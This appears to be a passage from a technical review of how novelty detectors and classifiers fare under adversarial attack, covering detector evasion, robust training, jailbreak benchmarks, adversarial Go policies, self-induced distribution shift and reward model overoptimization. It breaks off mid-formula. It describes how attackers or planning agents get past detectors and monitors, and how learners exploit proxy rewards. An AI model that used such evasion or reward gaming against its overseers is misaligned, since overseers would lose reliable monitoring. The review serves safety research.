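These results depend heavily on how many pixels the attacker can change. Fort enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384 before giving them to the network, and the main attack altered the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many pixels. When Fort altered the small images instead, with the same limit of 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell only to 93.11%. The relative variant's score fell to 90.13%, so the ranking of the two reversed.

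An attacker who can only upload a tiny file is much weaker than one who can supply a large photograph. The result for enlarged images is probably closer to most real uses, since cameras produce large pictures, but the 41.33% figure is not a fixed property of the detector.

The Mahalanobis detector was no safer from attack when the novel images were easier to detect. With house numbers as the novel images, the attack lowered its score from 99.40% to 34.47%, below its attacked score on the harder CIFAR-10 test. Fort regarded this as weak evidence that far novelty may be easier to disguise. At the least, a nearly perfect score on far novelty does not show that a detector is safe against this attacker.

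Averaging the novelty scores of two different networks improved detection under attack. In a test at a slightly lower resolution, the networks scored about 55% and 56% under attack with the Mahalanobis distance, while the combined detector scored 68.67%. With the relative distance, the combined detector reached 78.64%. Performance without an attack hardly changed, so a natural benchmark would have shown little benefit from adding the second network.

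### Training detectors on altered images

Researchers had known for several years that detectors were vulnerable to attack. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked ODIN, a detector that widens the gap in softmax confidence between familiar and novel images. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images in every novel dataset they tried. But when they altered ImageNet photographs by up to 8/255, ODIN missed 68.8% of them, and at up to 16/255 it missed 97.4%.

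Another detector in the same study never missed more than 47.5% of altered images, even when the alterations were large. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that its gradients were uninformative. If so, the result may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong detector.

They also attacked classifiers that had been adversarially trained on altered familiar images. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack made one of these classifiers give a chosen wrong label to 22.9% of familiar images. When the attack started from random noise, it succeeded 87.9% of the time. The training had made the classifier more robust near familiar images but left it vulnerable to many other inputs.

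An obvious response is to train on altered novel images too. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every category equal probability on a large collection of miscellaneous images. The paper's method, ALOE, alters both the familiar images and these outliers during training, each time searching for the most damaging change. The table compares the two methods, averaging results over six novel datasets. In the attacked tests, Chen and colleagues altered familiar and novel images by up to 1/255.

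| Familiar images | Training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 99.92% | 96.09% |
| Traffic signs | ALOE | 99.76% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 98.54% | 25.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 98.34% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 87.73% | 2.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 83.72% | 61.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the two detectors differ by 0.2 points on unaltered images and by 66 points on altered ones. A developer who chose by natural score would pick the one that fails on altered images. On CIFAR-100, robust training also lowered the natural score by four points, so the natural benchmark favors the fragile detector more clearly. On traffic signs, even the ordinary detector held up well against changes this small.

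Altering the outliers in training, as well as the familiar images, makes the detector more robust to attack. When Chen and colleagues altered only the familiar images, the score under attack on CIFAR-10 was 78.39%, well below ALOE's 91.26%.

ALOE's 91.26% is less reassuring than it sounds because, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector missed about 54% of altered novel images, compared with about 5% of unaltered ones. The tests also held the attack to the same size limit as the changes used in training, which favors the defense.

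### Searching for more natural outliers

Pixel-level changes are an unusual kind of novelty, and a detector might resist them but still fail on ordinary variation. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for failures among more natural-looking images. They rotated, shifted, stretched and recolored novel images, and trained an image generator on the novel dataset to produce new examples. Their search used only the detector's scores, not its gradients. Each search ran for 2,000 steps and kept the image the detector rated most familiar.

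With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, several detectors had natural scores above 99%. Under the searches, their scores spread out:

| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift and stretch | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 9.6% | 76.1% | 48.8% |
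| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 16.9% |

ATOM had undergone a form of robust training against pixel changes and resisted them almost completely, but it did much worse on generated house numbers. CSI showed the opposite pattern, probably because its training included transformations similar to the ones in the search. But CSI was also weak on generated faces, where it scored 48.4%. Yoon and colleagues found no detector that was robust to everything.

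The failures were often specific to one detector. Yoon and colleagues tested each detector on the images that the other detectors handled worst. Detectors with similar designs tended to fail on the same images, while CSI and a detector based on outlier exposure each caught the images on which the other failed. This fits Fort's finding that averaging helps, and it suggests combining detectors that work in different ways.

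These searches put a detector under much the same selection pressure as a planner would. Unlike the repeated-error attack on SelectiveNet, they can find new mistakes. On generated images, 2,000 steps without gradients were enough to lower every detector's score.

### Detecting the attack itself

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors could recognize attacks on classifiers. They altered familiar images so that a classifier would mislabel them, then checked whether the detectors flagged the altered images as unfamiliar. They judged all 16 detectors inadequate. Only the two based on Mahalanobis distance had partial success, against some of the attacks on one ImageNet classifier. The attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detectors.

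Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag these images. Chen and colleagues hold that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, so the detector should accept it. In a similar test they ran, the detectors flagged at most 13% of the altered images, and they considered this roughly right. Lorenz and colleagues would count the same result as a failure. For a system that can defer to a person, flagging seems better whenever the classifier would mislabel the image, whatever the picture shows. A claim of "adversarial robustness" can refer to either behavior, and a detector that does well by one definition may do badly by the other.

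In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors built to identify altered images and evaded all ten. Many of these detectors relied on a statistical property that altered images seemed to share. But the property was specific to the attacks their developers had tested, and an attacker who knew about the detector could produce altered images without it. On simple pictures of digits, some detectors forced the attacker to make larger changes, but that advantage mostly disappeared on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers test detectors against an attacker who knows how they work.

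Florian Tramèr later gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims of detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) contains a reduction, a proof that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels every unaltered image. Suppose also that for any change of up to 8/255, it either gives the correct label or flags the image. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never abstains and is correct for any change of up to 4/255:

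1. Take the image to be classified, which an attacker may have altered by up to 4/255.
2. Search all images within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. Output the system's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4/255 of the altered image, which is within 4/255 of the original, so the found image is within 8/255 of the original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier is always correct.

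This classifier's search would take far too long to run, but the classifier is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to more than a dozen detectors and found that most of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. The claims could still be true, since a robust classifier might exist that is too slow to run. But when a detection result implies a large, unannounced breakthrough in classification, it is more likely that the detector was tested against a weak attack.

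The reduction is about altered images of familiar things, so it doesn't directly cover a fox altered to look like a familiar animal. But a detector that separates familiar from novel images despite any small change is itself a robust classifier with two categories. Claims of robust novelty detection therefore warrant as much caution as claims of robust classification.

### Smoothing, and attackers who adapt

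Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report much better results from robust training than ALOE's in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their detector scored 95.77% on unaltered images and 94.70% under a standard attack with changes of up to 8/255. With CIFAR-100, it scored 87.26% on unaltered images, and four of the five attacks they tried raised that score slightly.

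That last result is a warning sign because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack that is good at fooling the detector should never improve its performance. The five attacks came from a general software toolbox and were designed to fool classifiers. The detector withstood them, but an attack aimed at its own unfamiliarity score could do considerably more damage.

Robust training also requires developers to retrain the classifier. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) propose ROSS, a defense that works with a classifier that is already trained. ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, scores them with an ordinary detector and takes the median score. This smoothing helps because a change tuned to one exact image often stops working when noise is added.

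ROSS also uses the spread of the 25 scores, since scores for novel images tend to vary more. In this method, a high score means familiar. Let m be the median score, s the typical deviation from it, and t a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed. If m is above t, the final score is

t + (m − t)(1 + λ/s),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. For example, let t be 0.6, m be 0.8 and λ be 0.05. An image with a spread of 0.05 gets a final score of 1.0, and an image with a spread of 0.2 gets 0.85. If m is below t, the final score is just m, because some very unfamiliar images produce scores that are stable but low.

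More noise gives more protection but makes ordinary images harder to recognize. The table shows this trade-off for CIFAR-10 when an attacker alters novel images to look familiar:

| Noise level | Unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 77.65% | 55.65% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 79.34% | 66.65% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 78.78% | 71.62% | 54.32% |
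| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.71% | 57.21% | 50.46% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the resulting drop in score on unaltered images as minimal. The score is more than six points lower than at the lowest noise level, which seems substantial. Under attack at 4/255, the detector scores 71.62% with ROSS at the chosen noise level, compared with 24.07% without ROSS.

At an attack strength of 8/255, ROSS raises the score from 3.51% to 54.32%, which is only slightly better than guessing. The best version of ROSS reached 58.81% on CIFAR-10 at this strength, and none exceeded 45% on CIFAR-100. ROSS is an improvement, but it mostly turns a detector that an attacker can control into one that is close to useless.

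Even these figures come from attacks that ignored the defense, because in the main experiments Stoica and colleagues computed the changes against the underlying detector, without the noise or the stability bonus. They also tested one attack aimed at ROSS itself, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255 and five noisy copies. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They argue that at this noise level an attacker already gets the most precise directions from the underlying detector.

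An attacker who knows more should in principle do at least as well as one who knows less. When an adaptive attack does worse than a simpler one, either the simpler attack was already close to the best possible or the adaptive attack needed more work. One brief test can't show which explanation is correct, but Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors, which is a good reason not to assume that the simpler attack was close to the best possible.

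### Whether tiny pixel changes are a realistic threat

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to much of this research, arguing that few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern for it. An attacker can also try ordinary inputs until one happens to fail. Studies that limit each pixel to a small change may therefore neglect the attacks that people would use.

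One reply is that these attacks are worth studying even without a real attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists other reasons to study them, including measuring worst-case behavior and comparing machines with people. A person who sees Fort's altered airplane still sees an airplane. If a detector's score depends on changes that people can't perceive, it isn't measuring what its users mean by novelty.

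Another reply is that attackers with fewer restrictions can still make small changes. If a detector fails against an attacker who can alter each pixel by at most 1/255, it also fails against one who can alter the image in any way.

Sehwag and colleagues carried out more realistic attacks. They designed and printed signs without requiring the changes to be hard to see, and a traffic-sign system classified them as the intended traffic signs 95.2% of the time. They also attacked a commercial service that screens images for explicit or violent content, without access to its model. With about 3,000 queries on average, they got the service to place each of 30 harmless images in any of its four objectionable categories.

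These replies work well only when a detector fails a pixel attack. An attacker with more freedom can still make small pixel changes, so a detector that fails against those changes is also vulnerable to that attacker, but one that withstands them may still fail against other attacks. ATOM kept a score of 99.2% under small pixel changes but fell to 61.6% on generated images. Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore justifies discounting robustness claims based on pixel attacks alone, but it gives little reason to dismiss failures under those attacks.

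### Agents that can't set pixels

In Fort's experiment, the attacker sets about 440,000 brightness values and knows how each one affects the detector. An agent that acts in the world has far less control. A warehouse robot can move a box or approach a shelf from the left, but its camera then records the scene with whatever shadows and blur are present. Fort showed that some images very close to ordinary photographs fool the detector. Experiments that alter pixels can't show whether the robot's actions could produce such an image.

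The lack of gradients may not be much of an obstacle if the agent can see the detector's scores. Yoon and colleagues needed only scores, and the attack on the content filter needed only the filter's answers. A planner that checks thousands of simulated plans against its detector has similar access. But a robot that has to act to learn whether the detector will flag an action would set off many alarms, and its operators would probably intervene long before the three-thousandth alarm. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many attempts an agent can make before anyone notices, which none of these experiments measured.

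The agent also has a different objective from Fort's attack, which only had to make an image look familiar. The agent benefits from evading the detector only if the same plan also scores well on its task, and such plans may be rare. But the agent has no 1/255 limit and can change a scene as much as its actions allow. The AUROC under attack is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on a detector's performance against such an agent, which might never encounter the errors that a gradient finds, or might find much larger ones.

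## Comparisons of natural and adversarial performance across models

Testing many models on both natural and adversarial inputs can show whether progress on natural shift usually comes with adversarial robustness. An attack on one detector can show that it is fragile, but is too little evidence to establish a general relationship. If the same models do well on both kinds of input, a good natural score is stronger evidence of robustness than in the earlier Bayes example. The largest comparisons cover image classifiers and language models, so they are only indirect evidence about novelty detectors.

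### Capability scores and rank correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score in three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
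2. Rescale each column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy.

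They then compared the capability ranking with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If n models have no ties and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones give about 0%, and exactly reversed ones give −100%.

Among Fort's four detectors, the two that scored best on unaltered images swap ranks under attack, and so do the other two. Each detector moves by one rank, so the sum of squared rank differences is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 60%. Four detectors are too few to conclude much from, since a random ordering would give a correlation of 60% or more about one time in five. The correlation also doesn't measure absolute performance. It is 60% even though every detector lost at least 25 points under attack.

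Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### Filtered test sets and attacks

The tests of adversarial robustness gave sharply different results. In the table, "jailbreak" means a prompt that gets a language model to do something its safety training should prevent.

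| Test | Where the hard inputs come from | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that older classifiers got wrong | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255, computed for each classifier | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distractions, mostly tuned on older language models | 65.5% |
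| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, tuned on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompt templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Prompts that another language model refined | −42.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Strings of text that a gradient search found | −28.4% |

If the underlying scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures mean that in a random pair of classifiers, the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy also does better on ImageNet-A about 94% of the time, but does better under the gradient attack only about 36% of the time. Results on AdvGLUE are hardly different from results on the original, unaltered questions, which had a correlation of 61.7% with capability.

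Ren and colleagues suggest that static adversarial benchmarks may track capability more than dynamic attacks do. This fits the image results, because the gradient attack is computed separately for each classifier. It fits the language results less well, because the jailbreak prompts came from existing collections that attackers had developed on other models, so they were about as static as ANLI. A more likely explanation for the language results is that ANLI questions have right answers, which a more capable model is more likely to find, while resisting a jailbreak depends more on which requests a model will refuse. Greater capability can even make a model score as less safe, since a weak model may fail to follow a complicated jailbreak and be scored as safe.

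The −41.8% figure is also less informative than it looks. The ImageNet-A result comes from 63 ordinarily trained classifiers of many designs, while the attack result comes from a separate group, largely ResNets (a common type of image classifier), trained against pixel changes of various sizes. Training against larger changes tends to raise accuracy under attack and lower ordinary accuracy, which would produce a negative correlation by itself. Using ordinary classifiers wouldn't have helped much, because an attack this strong usually reduces their accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little difference to rank them by. The result is good evidence of a trade-off within adversarial training, but it doesn't show that improving a classifier on natural images makes it easier to attack.

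A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A "safety score" from coin tosses would have a correlation near zero. A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something worth having, in which case that property will probably improve as models become more capable.

Ren and colleagues did not cover anomaly detection. The closest property they studied was calibration, which matters because many systems abstain when their confidence is low. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. On ImageNet, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 15.2%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even when calibration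 does not. A novelty benchmark could have the same ambiguity if researchers change the classifier and the detector together, although they usually hold the classifier fixed.

### How a fixed set of hard cases ages

ImageNet-A was built by adversarial filtering, in which researchers collect many natural inputs and keep those a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran the photographs through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and deleted any that either version labeled correctly or gave more than a 15% chance of belonging to the right category. They limited how often any one confusion could appear, to keep the mistakes varied, and then picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the first filter cut 81,413 photographs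 to 8,925, the second cut those to 1,452, and the final set kept 80.

People correctly label about 90% of the 7,500 images in the full set, and ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on normal photographs of the same categories. But DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, labeled only about 2% correctly. If its mistakes had been unrelated to those of ResNet-50, which was used for the filtering, it would have scored close to its usual accuracy, so the two classifiers must share many weaknesses.

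Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test detectors. It has 2,000 images of things that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one. They mixed these with 10,000 familiar images and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more of the unfamiliar images with fewer false alarms. Random guessing scores 16.67%, the unfamiliar share of the mixture. Using ResNet-50's confidence as the detector scored 16.2%, and none of three other methods did much better.

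Better classifiers scored higher on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for a newly trained ResNet-50. It scored 24.8% on ImageNet-O, which is still not far above guessing. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 1.68%.

ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so only ResNet-50 faces something like a worst case. Other classifiers face an adversarial test only to the extent that they share ResNet-50's weaknesses. As designs change, they share fewer of them, and the set becomes a collection of difficult photographs on which generally better classifiers do better. By the time Ren and colleagues tested it, classifiers ranked almost exactly the same on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet.

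An opponent would repeat the filtering on the new classifier. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after the first filter for ResNet-50. If a much better classifier left only 1%, about 800 would remain, ten times as many as the final set needed. Accuracy on the new set would again be close to zero, even though the classifier was much better. Filtering again for each model would preserve the selection pressure, but the scores would no longer be comparable across models, which is a large part of what makes a benchmark useful.

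### Later comparisons of language models

More recent work supports a weak positive link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and jailbreak safety with 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. The correlation was 8% across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 34% across an expanded set of 41. The interval for the larger estimate is 3% to 60%.

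The negative correlations in *Safetywashing* could be partly chance. Its 26 chat models include eight sizes of Qwen1.5, and even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of −31% would have a confidence interval of roughly −65% to 10%. Newer models may also differ because their developers trained them harder to refuse. The sign of the relationship seems uncertain, but all of these estimates are far below the 97.9% for ImageNet-A.

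Wang and colleagues also show that correlations across small groups of models can be misleading. With seven models, they found a correlation of −64% between recognizing harmless records of agents' actions and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 50%, positive or negative.

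Results on one adversarial test were a better predictor of results on another. After adjusting for capability, safety on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 72% with jailbreak safety across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 17% to 97%, and both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising. The result still suggests that to predict behavior under one kind of attack, developers should test a related kind before relying on general ability.

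In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, whatever ability they were supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently, even when they had the same stated subject, and some, including several on ethics, correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as a sign of bad design, because safety may have many separate parts.

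They also found that a benchmark's scoring format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge free-text answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they tested. ANLI has fixed answers, while jailbreak tests usually rely on a judge, so some of the gap between them may come from the scoring.

A model can also raise its refusal score by refusing more requests of every kind, and novelty detectors have the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that on R-Judge, a test of recognizing unsafe actions, always answering "unsafe" earned a higher official score than five of 21 real models. Comparisons of robustness therefore need to count false alarms as well.

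### Whether the failures share a cause

Correlations can't show why two kinds of failure go together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that small adversarial changes and random noise expose the same errors. If so, reducing errors on noisy images should also make attacks harder.

A geometric argument connects errors on noisy images to adversarial errors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each color of each pixel. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number moves the image a total distance of about 5.5, but only about 0.1 in any one direction. Suppose that a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors, and that noisy copies of an image cross it 1% of the time. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary is about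 0.23 from the original image. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach the boundary by moving the image just that far, which is less than a twentieth of the distance that the noise moves it.

In general, if noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at rate μ, the distance to a flat boundary is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors at about the distances this formula predicts. Training on noisy images and adversarial training each improved both kinds of robustness, though to different degrees.

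The formula also shows that large improvements in robustness to random noise correspond to much smaller improvements in adversarial robustness. Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement, moves the boundary from 0.23 to only about 0.48, which roughly doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

Random noise occurs naturally in cameras, but testing on it is a poor substitute for testing on snow or data from a new hospital. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. The slight harm that adversarial training did on ImageNet-A fits this pattern. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the poor results on natural shifts, and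 it helped in several cases. Results are similarly mixed in language research, where *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al.) describes methods that improve performance on one kind of shift but sometimes help and sometimes hurt on another.

There is therefore a strong case that models fail on small attacks and random noise for the same reason, but a much weaker case that this is true of small attacks and the natural shifts in most novelty benchmarks.

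### A superhuman player with a blind spot

On average, the Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its best-known strategy leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect until it is too late. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

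KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, so it always had an opponent, but copies of one program tend to share the same blind spots and rarely exploit them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, which should make it one of the easier settings for achieving robustness.

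### Being right every time

Even without an adversary, average accuracy can hide how often a system fails across repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 136 easy questions with three close variants each, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

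Sixteen independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. These correlated failures help the defender, as in the earlier table of detector misses. Even so, someone who could pick the worst attempt would find an error in about 14% of groups of sixteen, compared with about 3% for a single random attempt.

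Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, much as the ImageNet-A filter did, so these are not everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, and the best of those models now answer most of the questions correctly. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

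How errors are distributed across queries also matters for the forecasts by Jones and colleagues described earlier, because an average failure rate of 3% could mean that every query fails occasionally or that a few fail every time. The researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extend the pattern among the riskiest test queries. This is the best case for extrapolating from ordinary samples, but even for queries of the same kind, it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test.

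Models from different companies often fail on the same question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong runs. Anyone who found that variant by testing one company's model could probably use it against most of the others.

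## Experiments in which the system's own choices cause the shift

Unlike gradient attacks and jailbreaks, self-induced shift and selection pressure don't require someone who wants the system to fail, and researchers have studied both in experiments with no opponent.

### Learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied distribution shift that a system causes itself, which they call "auto-induced distributional shift". For example, a news recommender can drive away moderate readers. Such shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. The worry is that a system will become more accurate by making people easier to predict.

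Krueger and colleagues built two tiny tests to find out which learners will change their own future data to reduce their loss. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes 1 from the next, on average. A learner fails the test if it accepts the higher current loss to reduce the next one.

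The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round. Over many rounds, though, constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. The training objective counts only the current round, so the agent should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to improve its own future situation, which its objective doesn't reward.

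Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed. A learner that happened to improve its future inputs tended to score well at the selection step, so the method copied it.

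Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without this outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move was usually the same as its previous one, so it attributed rewards from having cooperated before to its current cooperation.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and affects how often that type of reader comes back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Among weaker ones, it caused less. The simulation shows that a change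 of training method can strengthen these feedback effects while the objective stays fixed. Krueger and colleagues built the effects into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are in real recommenders.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This nearly eliminated failures in the two small tests, though with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender.

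A novelty detector that checks one input at a time would probably miss this kind of shift, because after moderate readers leave, each remaining reader belongs to a type that the recommender has seen many times. Comparing whole batches of readers could reveal that moderate readers have left, but not that the same readers now click on different articles. PQ learning would not help with that second change either, because it assumes that the correct rule stays the same.

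A related theory, which *Performative Prediction* (2020) sets out, covers any model whose predictions influence the data it predicts. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that follows its deployment, and ℓ the loss. There are two natural notions of a good model:

- θ is stable if no other θ′ has a lower average loss ℓ(z; θ′) on data z from D(θ).
- θ is optimal if no other θ′ has a lower average loss on data from its own distribution, D(θ′).

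A stable model doesn't change when it is retrained on the data that result from its deployment. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares this to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of online learning algorithms converges to stability.

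In the test with two numbers, predicting zero for both is stable. But if the first number's variance is above 0.25, predicting just over 0.5 for the second gives a lower loss once the prediction's effect on the data is included. Krueger and colleagues count this behavior as failure, although it is optimal in the theory of performative prediction, which concerns how well a model can do given its influence on the world. They are testing whether a learner will exploit that influence when its designers would rather it didn't.

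### Optimizing a reward model too far

The best-measured shift of this kind comes from training language models. Developers often use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a network that scores new answers. They then train the language model, or policy, to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is only a proxy for people's judgment, and having people check the answers at every stage of training would be expensive.

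In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

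- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

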